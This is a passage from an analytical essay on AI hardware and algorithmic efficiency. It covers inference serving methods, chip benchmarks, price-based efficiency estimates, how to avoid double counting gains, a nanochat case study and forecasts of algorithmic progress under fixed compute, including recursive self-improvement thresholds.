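On the GB300, the strictest limit reduces output by more than 60%. The reduction would probably be larger if MLCommons (2026) did not allow speculative decoding, a method of producing several tokens per step, in that part of the test.

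### Methods for serving more tokens

Serving software stores keys and values, the vectors that attention needs from earlier tokens, in a key-value cache. Without it, producing the thousandth token would mean processing the previous 999 again. The software can also reuse a cache across requests, which matters greatly for agents because they resend the same growing history each time. In AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays real sessions with coding agents, the median input is 140,000 tokens. With ideal caching, the chip could reuse a median of 99.2% of the input, which would leave about 1,100 new tokens to process. However, caches take up memory that could otherwise be used to serve more users at once.

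Lower precision speeds up the arithmetic and also shrinks the model. In NVIDIA's 4-bit format, the 70-billion-parameter model would take up about 39 GB, so reading it would take little more than half as long. However, lower precision may make the answers worse. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored very slightly higher at 8 bits than at 4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Modern models find these problems too easy for the test to reveal much of a difference.

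In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one step. The main model keeps the proposals up to the first one it rejects, then adds a token of its own. If the draft has k tokens and each has a probability p of passing once the earlier ones have passed, the average number of tokens per step is

(1 − p^(k+1)) / (1 − p)

With three draft tokens and p = 0.8, the main model produces an average of about 2.95 tokens per pass. Some models, including DeepSeek-R1, have extra output layers that propose the draft tokens, so they don't need a separate draft model. Patel and colleagues found that using these layers reduced the cost of serving DeepSeek-R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens in one configuration. The benefit is smaller in large batches, because checking the draft uses arithmetic units that the batch already keeps busy.

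Mixture-of-experts models need less arithmetic per token than dense models of the same size. DeepSeek-V3, on which DeepSeek-R1 is based, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, according to MLCommons (2026), which cuts the arithmetic to about an eighteenth. Memory traffic falls by less, because the tokens in a large batch go to nearly all the experts, whose parameters must then be read from memory. Spreading one copy of the model over 32 chips reduces the traffic per chip to about 21 billion parameters per step, compared with 84 billion when every group of eight chips has its own copy.

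This arrangement depends on fast links between chips. Patel and colleagues measured almost three times as much output from a Blackwell GPU in a 72-GPU rack as from nearly the same GPU in an eight-GPU server when each user received 60 tokens per second. At 130 tokens per second, the advantage had almost disappeared. Two fleets with the same number of similar chips can therefore produce very different amounts of output.

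Distillation can reduce both memory use and arithmetic. If an 8-billion-parameter student could match the 70-billion-parameter model on a task, the H100 would read about a ninth as much weight data per step and have 72 GB free for caches instead of 10. This counts as higher output only on tasks where the student is as good as the larger model, and the compute used for the teacher complicates the accounting, as it does for training.

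As with training methods, the gains overlap. Batching and speculative decoding, for instance, both use the same idle arithmetic units. Combining methods also takes engineering work. Patel and colleagues found that AMD's MI355X performed well with some of the main optimisations, but was not competitive with NVIDIA's chips when running 4-bit arithmetic combined with experts spread across many chips and separate groups of chips for prefill and decoding.

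### Software gains on the same chips

New chips can improve a great deal in their first months. NVIDIA compared results for the GB300 in two MLPerf rounds six months apart.

| Tokens per second per GB300 | 2025 (v5.1) | April 2026 (v6.0) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, with speed limit | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.8× |
| DeepSeek-R1, no speed limit | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.7× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with speed limit | 170 | 259 | 1.5× |
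| Llama 3.1 405B, no speed limit | 224 | 271 | 1.2× |

NVIDIA attributes the DeepSeek-R1 gains to faster low-level programs, merging of small operations and a better division of requests among the chips. Progress continued more slowly over the next five months. On systems of 288 GB300s, output rose another 30% with the speed limit and 8% without it. (These large systems produce less per chip than the smaller one behind the 8,064, which is why the September figure of 7,000 looks like a decline.)

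Software improvements raise output much less on mature chips. Between October 2025 and February 2026, output per B200 doubled at some speeds on InferenceX, while output per H200, an older chip, did not change in one widely used configuration. Patel and colleagues explain that the H200's software was already close to the chip's limit. A company that kept its H100s would probably also gain little, except from changes to the model.

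Software can also let chips run models at speeds that were previously out of reach. TileRT, a program that compiles the whole decoding process into one continuous operation, served a single user at 340 tokens per second on eight B200s. The previous best on InferenceX for the same model was 181 tokens per second, on GB300s. Serving one user at a time necessarily keeps output per chip low.

OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (July 2026) reports that changes to the company's serving software cut its end-to-end serving costs by 20%, and that better speculative decoding made token generation more than 15% more efficient. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the engineering work. A 20% lower cost means 1.25 times as much output per dollar. If the second gain came on top of the first, the total would be about 1.44 times, but the 20% may already include it. OpenAI did not say how long the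 work took, so neither figure gives an annual rate.

### Gains from new chips

Under MLPerf's strictest speed requirement, Rubin produces 2.5 times as many DeepSeek-R1 tokens per chip as the GB300. This is close to the 2.4-fold increase in memory bandwidth, as expected when reading from memory is the bottleneck. Without a speed requirement, the gain is 1.75 times, though this may well rise because Rubin's software is new. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* advertises a gain of up to 3.7 times, which matches the fastest test of a different model, which describes images.

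The gain per watt is smaller. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* lists power ratings of 2,300 W for a Rubin GPU and 1,400 W for a GB300. Dividing by the ratio of these ratings reduces the 2.5-fold gain to about 1.5-fold, and the 1.75-fold gain to less than 1.1-fold.

Comparing chips at a speed the older one can barely reach produces very large ratios. Patel and colleagues found that at 116 tokens per second per user, a GB300 using 4-bit numbers delivered up to 100 times the output of an H100 using 8-bit numbers, although its peak arithmetic speed in those formats is less than eight times as high. The ratio is so large because an H100 system can serve hardly any users at that speed. The GB300's advantage in tokens per dollar was 65 times at 116 tokens per second per user, but 9.7 times at 40. For a company planning to replace its fleet, the relevant ratio is the one at the speed its customers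 need.

The same effect appears in the results for Jalapeño, the first inference chip OpenAI designed for itself. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip's output per kilowatt with that of NVIDIA's chips on InferenceX, counting input and output tokens together. The power ratings in the same post (700 W for Jalapeño, 1,200 W for the GB200 and 1,400 W for the GB300) let readers calculate output per chip.

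| Model and comparison chip | Peak output per kW | Peak output per chip | Fastest speed per user (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, GB200 | 1.9× | 1.1× | 1,459 against 535 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GB300 | 1.7× | 0.83× | 700 against 169 |
| Kimi K2.5, GB300 | 1.5× | 0.77× | 694 against 182 |

Jalapeño delivers 104 times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt on DeepSeek-R1 when each user receives 169 tokens per second, the fastest rate the GB300 can reach. At peak output, Jalapeño produces more than the GB300 per kilowatt but less per chip. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* criticises the per-kilowatt measure as flattering to Jalapeño, and notes that OpenAI published no comparison with the GB300 on GPT-OSS. In MLPerf, the GB300 produces about 1.3 times as many GPT-OSS tokens as the GB200, so Jalapeño would probably produce less per chip than the GB300 on that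 model too.

OpenAI argues that power is the more useful basis for comparison, which is right for a company short of electricity. A company limited to a fixed number of chips would get more total output from GB300s and would choose Jalapeño mainly for fast responses. SemiAnalysis watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. SemiAnalysis had not seen results on AgentX, whose long sessions are closer to real use. Jalapeño achieved its speeds without speculative decoding, so it may have room to improve.

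### Using prices to measure efficiency

Companies rarely publish the output of their chips, but they do publish prices. *The Price of Progress*, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues revised in March 2026, uses prices to estimate how quickly serving a model of constant quality becomes more efficient. The first step is to calculate what it cost to run each model on a test, by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price on the market at the time. The main dataset, for the science test GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models between April 2024 and November 2025. The next step is to fit

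ln(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × time

so that β₂ measures how fast the cost falls when the score stays the same.

The main estimate excludes any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost. It covers only open models, whose parameters anyone can download, because competing hosts should keep their prices close to cost. For these models, the cost fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. *The Price of Progress* divides this by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The mathematics test gave almost the same result.

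The hardware adjustment is slightly too large, because its source found that performance per dollar rose 30% a year, and dividing by 1.3 gives 3.5×. The choice of which models to include matters far more. With all open models in the sample, the hardware-adjusted factor for GPQA Diamond is 0.85×, which means no measurable progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the excluded models had other aims, such as speed. That is reasonable, but excluding models because they fail to improve on earlier ones also helps to produce a falling trend. The 3× figure best describes the gain available to a company that always picks the best model for its purpose, whether that gain comes from smaller models, better data or better serving software.

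Forecasters still rely on the estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives the estimate half the weight in its own figure for efficiency progress and divides the other half among three other measures.

Prices are a weak proxy for chip output, because margins change too. Even hosts of open models can charge well above cost. Patel and colleagues estimate that the cloud company Crusoe, which charged $5.40 per million output tokens for DeepSeek-R1, could serve them for no more than $2.96 if it used the best methods. Competition could therefore cut the price by a factor of 1.8 without any chip producing more tokens. Promotions also distort prices, and *The Price of Progress* has to leave out models offered for free. A chip shortage raises rents, and therefore token prices, even when the chips produce just as many tokens.

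The day before OpenAI's July post reported its 20% cost reduction, the company cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. Anyone who inferred chip output from that price would have concluded that it rose fivefold overnight. Prices also depend on speed. Anthropic charged 6 to 12 times the normal price for a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that was about 2.5 times as fast, while OpenAI charged twice the normal price for a similar increase in speed with GPT-5.6 Sol.

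### From tokens to completed tasks

Customers want finished work, and reasoning models and agents use many more tokens to produce it. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running its tests on the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even though token prices generally fell. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when the cost of the test stayed the same.

A better measure of a fleet's output would be

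**completed tasks per chip-hour = 3,600 × tokens per second per chip × success rate / tokens per attempt**

The next table applies the formula to the GB300's six-month software gain on DeepSeek-R1. The token rates are NVIDIA's, and the other inputs are invented to represent a switch to a model that reasons longer.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per chip | 2,907 | 8,064 |
| Tokens per attempt | 10,000 | 50,000 |
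| Success rate | 60% | 80% |
| Completed tasks per chip-hour | 628 | 464 |

The chip's token output nearly tripled, but it completed 26% fewer tasks. At these success rates, tokens per attempt could have grown 3.7-fold before the number of completed tasks began to fall. The switch might still be worthwhile if the additional successes were on problems the earlier model could never solve, or if failures took a lot of work to find and correct.

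Tokens per task can also go down. OpenAI reports that better handling of earlier reasoning and context raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens and no change to the model. If the score is treated as a success rate, successes per token rose about 17-fold, far more than any software gain in tokens per second. However, the starting point was unusually wasteful, and one benchmark is weak evidence about ordinary work.

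Comparing token counts between companies is less informative. Friar (2026) writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that GPT-5.6 Sol set a record on a coding index with 54% fewer output tokens than another leading model. If the other model were much smaller, it could still have used less chip time. When a company compares its own models, it can avoid this problem by recording chip-hours per success, including time spent on failed attempts.

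## Combining the measurements for a fixed fleet

To estimate what a fixed fleet could achieve, a company multiplies its hardware gain by its algorithmic gain. The imagined fleet has 100,000 H100s, each with a dense 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, a 90-day run (7.78 million seconds) on the whole fleet performs

100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

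Epoch AI uses the same multiplication to estimate the training compute of published models, although it often has to assume the utilisation. The imagined run is a realistic size, since Epoch AI's database of *Compute-intensive models* lists 4.64 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3, which xAI trained on 100,000 H100s.

### Replacing the chips

The B200, a Blackwell GPU slightly slower than the one in the GB200, has a dense 16-bit peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Replacing every H100 with a B200 multiplies the fleet's speed by 2.3, so the same 90-day run performs 7.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

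Most companies would spread the purchases out. If the company replaces a quarter of its chips with B200s each year, half the fleet is new after two years, and the gain is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.3, or about 1.6. But by waiting, the company could buy Rubins for the second batch, which are four times as fast as H100s at 16 bits. That would raise the gain to 2.1, nearly as much as replacing the whole fleet with B200s at the start, with half as many new chips.

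A mixed fleet may not reach these averages in a single training run. The chips exchange results at every step, so if each has the same share of the work, the B200s wait for the H100s and the run is no faster than before. To avoid this, the developers could either give the B200s more work or train on the 50,000 B200s alone, which together are 1.14 times as fast as the original fleet, and use the H100s for experiments and for serving customers.

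### Adding algorithmic progress

The next table applies three rates of algorithmic progress over two years. The doubling every 13 months is Forethought's figure for runs held at 10^18 FLOP. The 3× a year comes from language models published up to 2023. The 10× a year is a guess by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, and it includes gains from data and post-training. The reference algorithm is the company's method at the start.

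| Algorithmic rate | Algorithmic gain | Total, no chips replaced | Total, a quarter replaced each year | Total, all replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 13 months | 3.6× | 3.6× | 5.9× | 8× |
| 3× a year | 9× | 9× | 15× | 20× |
| 10× a year | 100× | 100× | 160× | 230× |

The result depends far more on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress than on the choice of chips. Replacing the whole fleet multiplies the result by 2.3, while moving from the slowest rate to the fastest multiplies it by 28. New chips are equivalent to about 15 months of algorithmic progress at the slowest rate and about four months at the fastest.

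The algorithmic rate is also the least certain input. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the required compute halves every 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months. Over two years, that interval implies a gain of between 2.1× and about 4,100×, a wider range than that of all the values in the table. Ho's later guess has an 80% interval of 2× to 50× a year, or 4× to 2,500× over two years. With ranges this wide, refining the hardware figure to two decimal places would add little.

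A company that never replaces its chips gets the totals in the third column, less a little for chips that fail. It may still have some one-time gains available. Raising utilisation from 40% to 50% would add a factor of 1.25. Switching from 16 to 8 bits would add a factor of 2, almost as much as buying B200s. At the three algorithmic rates, the totals would then be about 7×, 18× and 200×, provided that the models learn as well at the lower precision and the chips stay as busy. (The owner of the B200s could make the same switch.)

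The hardware and algorithmic gains also interact, because replacing the fleet makes the run 2.3 times as large and a scale-dependent method gains more in a larger run. A Transformer run's effective compute, measured against an LSTM, grows as the actual compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39, using the slopes that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to the two architectures. A run 2.3 times as large would therefore have 3.1 times the effective compute. The additional factor of 1.4 belongs in the compute-equivalent gain, which the company should measure at the new run size. If it instead uses a published rate from years of growing runs, that rate may already include some of this effect.

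### How double counting arises

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes gives two examples of how a developer could count one improvement twice. In the first, a company running its chips at 60% utilisation buys more of them. Passing data between chips is harder in the larger cluster, so utilisation falls to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might call this recovery a 1.5× algorithmic gain. But if the number of chips doubled, useful arithmetic also doubled, and that doubling already includes the recovery. Multiplying it by 1.5 to get 3× would count the recovery twice.

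A fixed fleet can run into the same problem when it replaces its chips. If utilisation on the new B200s starts 12% lower than on the well-tuned H100s, as it did in the MLPerf comparison of GB200s with H100s, the initial gain is 2.0 rather than 2.3. Engineers may later recover the 12%, but the 2.3 already includes that recovery because it is calculated with 40% utilisation for both chips.

In Byrnes's second example, a company buys chips that support a lower-precision number format, and its staff adapt their training method so that the model still learns well. The cost of a training run falls by a factor of 1.3. The staff could fairly describe this as an algorithmic improvement, and an analyst comparing the chips' specifications would find the same 1.3 in peak speed per dollar. Multiplying the two figures would count the same gain twice and give 1.7.

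One commenter on the post objects that new chips are hard to separate from the software written for them, since using a chip's new features is itself an optimisation. That is a good reason not to try to divide the credit between chip designers and programmers. Planners only need a convention that counts the gain once.

Byrnes offers these examples as a possible explanation for an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that progress had reached about 4× a year. Amodei wrote that an earlier figure of 1.68× did not take efficiency and hardware into account, which suggests that the 4× may include them. If it does, a company that multiplied two years of progress at this rate (16×) by 2.3 for its B200s would count the gain from the new chips twice. Byrnes is not sure of this explanation and notes that he has no experience training language models.

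### Assigning each gain to one factor

The safest rule is to record every factor in the identity at the start and end of the period, then divide the second value by the first:

- For the number of chips, count them.
- For peak speed, use the dense figure for the number format in the run.
- For utilisation, use the share of that same peak.
- For running time, use the time the fleet spends on the run.
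- For the compute-equivalent gain, compare only FLOP, not time or money.

In Byrnes's first example, utilisation starts and ends at 60%, so its factor is 1 however much work went into the recovery. A change that affects several factors contributes to each separately. For instance, moving to 8 bits raises the peak but may lower utilisation, because the chips wait longer for data.

Other conventions also work if they aren't mixed. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* divides effective compute into cluster size, chip performance, training duration, hardware efficiency, algorithmic efficiency and data quality. It rates chips by their 16-bit peak and counts both utilisation and number format as hardware efficiency. It estimates that, about four years after GPT-3, OpenAI could train an equally capable model with 170 times fewer FLOP but about 413 times fewer GPU-hours, after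 adjusting for the GPUs' peak speeds. The 413× figure already includes a hardware efficiency gain of about 2.5×, so a company that adopted it and then added its own improvement in utilisation would count that improvement twice.

The essay also accounts for overlap between methods by putting the improvements in a fixed order and estimating each one assuming the earlier ones are already in place. It reduces the gain from the modern Transformer recipe from about 6× in small published tests to 2.5×, because such gains often shrink in larger models. These adjustments are guesses, but multiplying the published gains would probably give too high a total.

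The boundary between algorithms and data is harder to draw. Another commenter on Byrnes's post argues that synthetic training text should count as an algorithmic improvement, because better algorithms produce it. The company gets the same total whether it counts the text as data or as an algorithmic improvement, as long as it measures the new data and the new method together.

### A real case

Karpathy's nanochat provides a real example of a total improvement to divide into its parts. Karpathy, quoted by Willison, says that OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per TPU-hour. In January 2026, nanochat trained a model that beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests of reasoning and knowledge, in 3.04 hours on eight H100s. This cost about $73, or about 600 times less.

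Part of the division is simple arithmetic. Chip-hours fell from 5,376 to about 24, a factor of 221, and the hourly price of a chip fell from $8 to about $3, a factor of 2.7. But the 221 mixes faster chips with better software, methods and data. Byrnes suggests how the whole 600× might split:

| Source | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | Calculated from a general trend of 30% a year |
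| Learning algorithms | 5× | Guess |
| Optimisation | 2.5× | Guess |
| Better data | 8× | Guess |
| Total | 600× | Recorded training times and rental prices |

Only the total comes from records of the two runs. Byrnes says he did not check the split in detail and offers it as consistent with his wider argument.

The evidence for the hardware factor isn't specific to these two chips. Growth of 30% a year for seven years gives 6.3×. Epoch AI's measured rate for chips bought from 2023 to 2025 is 49% a year, which would give 16× over the same period. That rate covers later purchases, including Blackwell chips that nanochat did not use, so it isn't a better estimate for this case. But using 16× instead of 6× for hardware would reduce the gain left for the other three factors to explain from 100× to about 37×.

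The optimisation factor is easier to check for the 2025 run than for the 2019 run. According to Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), training the model takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Eight H100s at their 16-bit peak could perform 8.7 × 10^19 FLOP in 3.04 hours, so utilisation was a little under half. If the whole 2.5× came from utilisation, OpenAI's 2019 run would have reached slightly less than 20%. A commenter questions this, saying that TPUs typically get closer to their peak than GPUs do on plain matrix multiplication (about 95% against 60%), but allows that the original program may simply have been inefficient.

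Patel and Han offer a partial test of the factors for algorithms and data, since their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, not far below nanochat's. Byrnes's 5× and 8× look reasonable beside their 3.7× for recipes and 12× for data. However, he multiplies his to get 40×, while their combined gain was only about 15×. With 15× for recipes and data and 6× for hardware, optimisation would have to account for nearly 7×, and the 2019 run would have used only about 7% of its chips' peak. More likely, one of the other factors is too small. nanochat uses a different recipe and different data, which may improve CORE scores more than they would improve results on Patel and Han's tests.

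A split of 16× for hardware, 2.5× for optimisation and 15× for recipes and data together also comes to about 600×. To choose between the two splits, somebody would have to run the 2019 program on H100s, then add the new software, recipe and data one at a time.

nanochat's own leaderboard shows what such measurements look like, because every entry after GPT-2 used eight H100s. Three changes reduced the time by a third in five weeks:

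| Listed change | Training time (hours) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| First record, January 2026 | 3.04 | – |
| 8-bit arithmetic and a larger model trained on slightly too little data | 2.91 | 1.04× |
| Larger batches | 2.76 | 1.05× |
| New dataset, NVIDIA's ClimbMix | 2.02 | 1.37× |

The change of dataset is the clearest evidence in this case that data matters, and it reduced the cost to $48, about 1/900 of the 2019 cost. The 8-bit record is a good test of the accounting rule. If the format doubled the peak speed but training became only 1.04 times as fast, the product of utilisation and the compute-equivalent gain must have fallen by almost half. Counting only the format's twofold gain would greatly overstate the improvement.

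A company that kept its old chips would not benefit from the hardware factor, and could benefit from the optimisation factor only once. On Byrnes's figures, that leaves a 40× gain over seven years, or about 1.7× a year. Patel and Han's joint measurement gives 1.57× a year. Both are slightly slower than the lowest rate in the fleet calculation, a doubling every 13 months (about 1.9× a year). But both come from training runs several million times smaller than the fleet's, and exclude post-training.

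### What a published figure must state

A published figure for AI progress on fixed hardware should come with six details. Omitting the number format, for instance, can hide a factor of two. Omitting the reference algorithm can hide even more, since in Gundlach and colleagues' example the choice of algorithm determines whether annual growth is 63% or zero. The table gives all six details for the fleet's 20× (all chips replaced, with algorithms improving 3× a year) and for nanochat's 600×.

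| Item | Fleet, 20× | nanochat, 600× |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet case | Same number of chips, all replaced | No fixed fleet; the figure compares dollars |
| Number format | 16-bit, dense | 16-bit for nanochat; not given for GPT-2 |
| Reference algorithm | The company's method at the start | OpenAI's 2019 training of GPT-2 |
| Compute scale | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, rising to 7.0 × 10^26 | About 4 × 10^19 FLOP for nanochat |
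| Capability test | Loss on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, the basis of the 3× rate | CORE |
| Period | Two years from the start | 2019 to January 2026 |

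## Forecasting a fixed fleet's progress

The two-year totals for the imagined fleet assume that algorithms keep improving at a constant rate. That is doubtful for a fixed fleet, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and the compute available for experiments grew quickly over the years in which the published rates were measured. Whitfill and colleagues, whose study of time horizons gave an algorithmic gain of 3.5× a year, built a model in which that gain depends on growth in compute.

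### Research with a fixed amount of compute

In the model, capability depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the compute-equivalent gain. Researchers raise A at a rate given by

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments. The formula comes from a standard economic model of how research produces ideas. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help. If λ is 0.5, for example, four times as many experiments double the pace of research. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and has no connection with the β in the scaling laws.

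Dividing by A shows that the proportional growth rate of A varies as E^λ/A^β. Each doubling of A divides this rate by 2^β unless E rises to compensate. When E grows at a constant rate, the two effects eventually balance, and A grows at λ/β times that rate.

Now suppose E stops growing. Let A equal 1 at that moment and let g be its growth rate. The equation becomes

dA/dt = g × A^(1−β)

Collecting the A terms on one side and integrating gives A^β = 1 + βgt, so

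A(t) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

If the initial rate is 3× a year, g is ln 3, or about 1.10. The table shows the total gain for several values of β.

| Years after the freeze | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | No slowdown (β = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1× | 2.4× | 2.6× | 3× |
| 2 | 3.2× | 4.4× | 5.8× | 9× |
| 5 | 6.5× | 14× | 32× | 243× |
| 10 | 12× | 42× | 200× | 59,000× |

The growth rate halves after 1/(βg) years, which is 11 months if β is 1 and 22 months if β is 0.5. By the end of the fifth year, algorithms would be improving by about 1.18× a year if β is 1 and 1.34× if β is 0.5. A company that assumed a constant 3× a year would overestimate its cumulative gain by a factor of two or three after two years, and by a factor of 17 to 37 after five.

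β is so uncertain because past growth mainly lets us estimate the ratio λ/β. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Whitfill that this ratio is about 0.95 at OpenAI. A β of 1 with a λ of 0.95 and a β of 0.5 with a λ of 0.475 both give this ratio, but they imply very different results under a freeze.

A company that can replace its chips with faster ones can progress faster, because it can run more experiments as well as larger training runs. If chips get 1.4 times as fast each year and λ/β is 0.95, algorithms eventually improve by about 1.38× a year. Training runs also grow 1.4× a year, so effective compute grows about 1.9× a year. In the earlier two-year calculation, the choice of chips mattered much less than the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, but over a longer period, how quickly chips improve may largely determine that rate.

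### The published forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues modelled a slowdown in compute growth rather than a freeze. They used OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data to reconstruct the company's compute for training and experiments from 2018 to 2025, and found that it grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon of its models. For later years they used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute grows at close to the old rate until about 2028 and then slows. They also assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving as before.

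In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's forecasts, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after compute growth slows.

The same model, with the paper's sensitivity of 0.454, gives a rough forecast for the imagined fleet. If the company adds no new chips, an algorithmic gain of 6.5× to 14× over five years would make the horizon only 2.3 to 3.3 times as long. If the horizon instead doubled every seven months, as horizons did from 2019 to 2025, it would become about 380 times as long over the same period. If the company kept replacing its chips with faster ones, so that the fleet's speed grew 1.4 times each year, the horizon would eventually double every 2.3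 years. These forecasts are probably too pessimistic for current models, since horizons have recently grown faster than a sensitivity of 0.454 can easily explain.

The evidence for the sensitivity comes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each include models of several sizes trained in much the same way. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted them well, but the largest models fell slightly below it. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

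They also tested a version in which progress depends on human researchers as well as experiments. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6× a year, and in this version halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Under a complete compute freeze, the same equation implies that algorithms would eventually improve by about 1.35× a year if the company kept hiring at that rate. But it would need more than ten times as many staff after five years, so hiring is an expensive way to offset a shortage of chips.

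A stronger challenge to the model is that horizon growth has changed when compute growth has not. *METR Time Horizons* considers what would follow if the 3.5-month doubling time of 2024–25 lasted only two years. Horizons would still end up about ten times as long as the seven-month trend implied. That gain equals about two years of ordinary progress, and developers would have made it without raising their compute spending any faster than before. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the likely cause, and a smooth model cannot predict when the next such change will come.

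### The feedback threshold

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the main limit on research. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems that do AI research improve themselves faster and faster without extra hardware. They acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and cite work on it by Tom Davidson of Forethought. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note by Whitfill and Tom Cunningham for METR, considers whether the feedback could be strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining.

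In the simplest case, research input rises in proportion to A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers or more capable ones. When A doubles, the additional research speeds up progress by a factor of 2^λ, but ideas also become harder to find, which slows progress by a factor of 2^β. Each doubling of A therefore takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, and more time if λ is smaller. With β at 0.5, a λ of 0.8 would raise the growth rate by 23% at each doubling, and a λ of 0.4 would lower it by 7%.

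Ho and Whitfill's ratio of 0.95 is just below the threshold, but it applies to labour and experiments combined. They estimate that labour accounts for 67% of this research input. If AI labour rises with A while the compute for experiments stays fixed, the figure to compare with the threshold is 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.64. Labour alone would cross the threshold only if λ/β exceeded about 1.5.

Feedback below the threshold would still make a large difference. The next table shows the formula's results with β = 1 and an initial rate of 3× a year, assuming AI does all the research from the start.

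| What rises in proportion to A | λ | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 6.5× |
| AI labour | 0.95 | 20× |
| AI labour and useful experiments | 0.95 | 130× |
| AI labour and useful experiments | 1 | 243× |

Better algorithms could let researchers run more useful experiments on fixed hardware by reducing the compute each test needs, but only if these smaller tests remain informative. Some improvements depend on scale, and researchers may have to test them near the size of their largest runs. In that case, efficiency gains will improve the models in each test without reducing the compute it uses.

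The last two rows of the table also show how hard it is to forecast near the threshold. Increasing λ from 0.95 to 1, a change far smaller than any realistic margin of error, nearly doubles the five-year gain. If λ were 1.2, the formula would reach infinity after about four and a half years. In practice some other limit, such as the time each experiment takes, would apply before then, but the formula does not indicate when.

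AI systems will probably take over research gradually. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes earlier models, including GATE, that divide research and development into many tasks, with AI automating more of them as it improves. In these models, better AI speeds up further AI progress only weakly at first, because people still have to do the remaining tasks.

### Do experiments limit research?

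The calculation with AI labour assumes that a company can always make up for limited experiments with more research labour, although with diminishing returns. Suppose instead that research input is the harmonic mean of labour and experiments:

research input = 2 / (1/L + 1/E)

With L and E both starting at 1, ten times the labour multiplies research input by 1.8, and unlimited labour only doubles it. The five-year gain with β = 1 would then be at most 12×, compared with 6.5× without AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu's two models gave opposite answers, so they do not settle which case is closer to the truth.

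In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated that developers could have made about half of them with eight H100s, or with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2. The imagined fleet could run 12,500 eight-GPU projects at once. But among innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. A fixed fleet would therefore have plenty of compute for small discoveries but increasingly too little for the largest.

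METR interviewed two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, who set 25 of its 82 records. Each spent only about $3,000–4,000 on GPU time for all their records. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They spent most of their time on ideas that failed. This is good evidence about a contest in which a full test takes less than two minutes, but METR notes that developers may need millions of dollars' worth of compute to test how well a pretraining method works in a frontier model.

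The speedrun also provides a direct estimate of β. METR found that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human labour throughout the record's fall from three minutes to about one and a half. Further improvements did not become noticeably harder to find, which implies a β close to zero. In the fixed-compute formula, that would let exponential growth continue.

There are several reasons not to rely on this. An AI model estimated the labour behind most records from their code, and its estimates agreed only weakly with the contributors' own. The contributors could also draw on outside research, and METR could not count the resources that went into it. METR doubts that β would stay near zero beyond a doubling, and the gains in the forecasts above are much larger than that.

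### How much agents can improve the speedrun

The threshold calculations depend on AI systems being able to replace researchers. METR tested this by measuring the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Agents usually do better than people on small budgets but run out of good ideas sooner, so people overtake them on larger ones.

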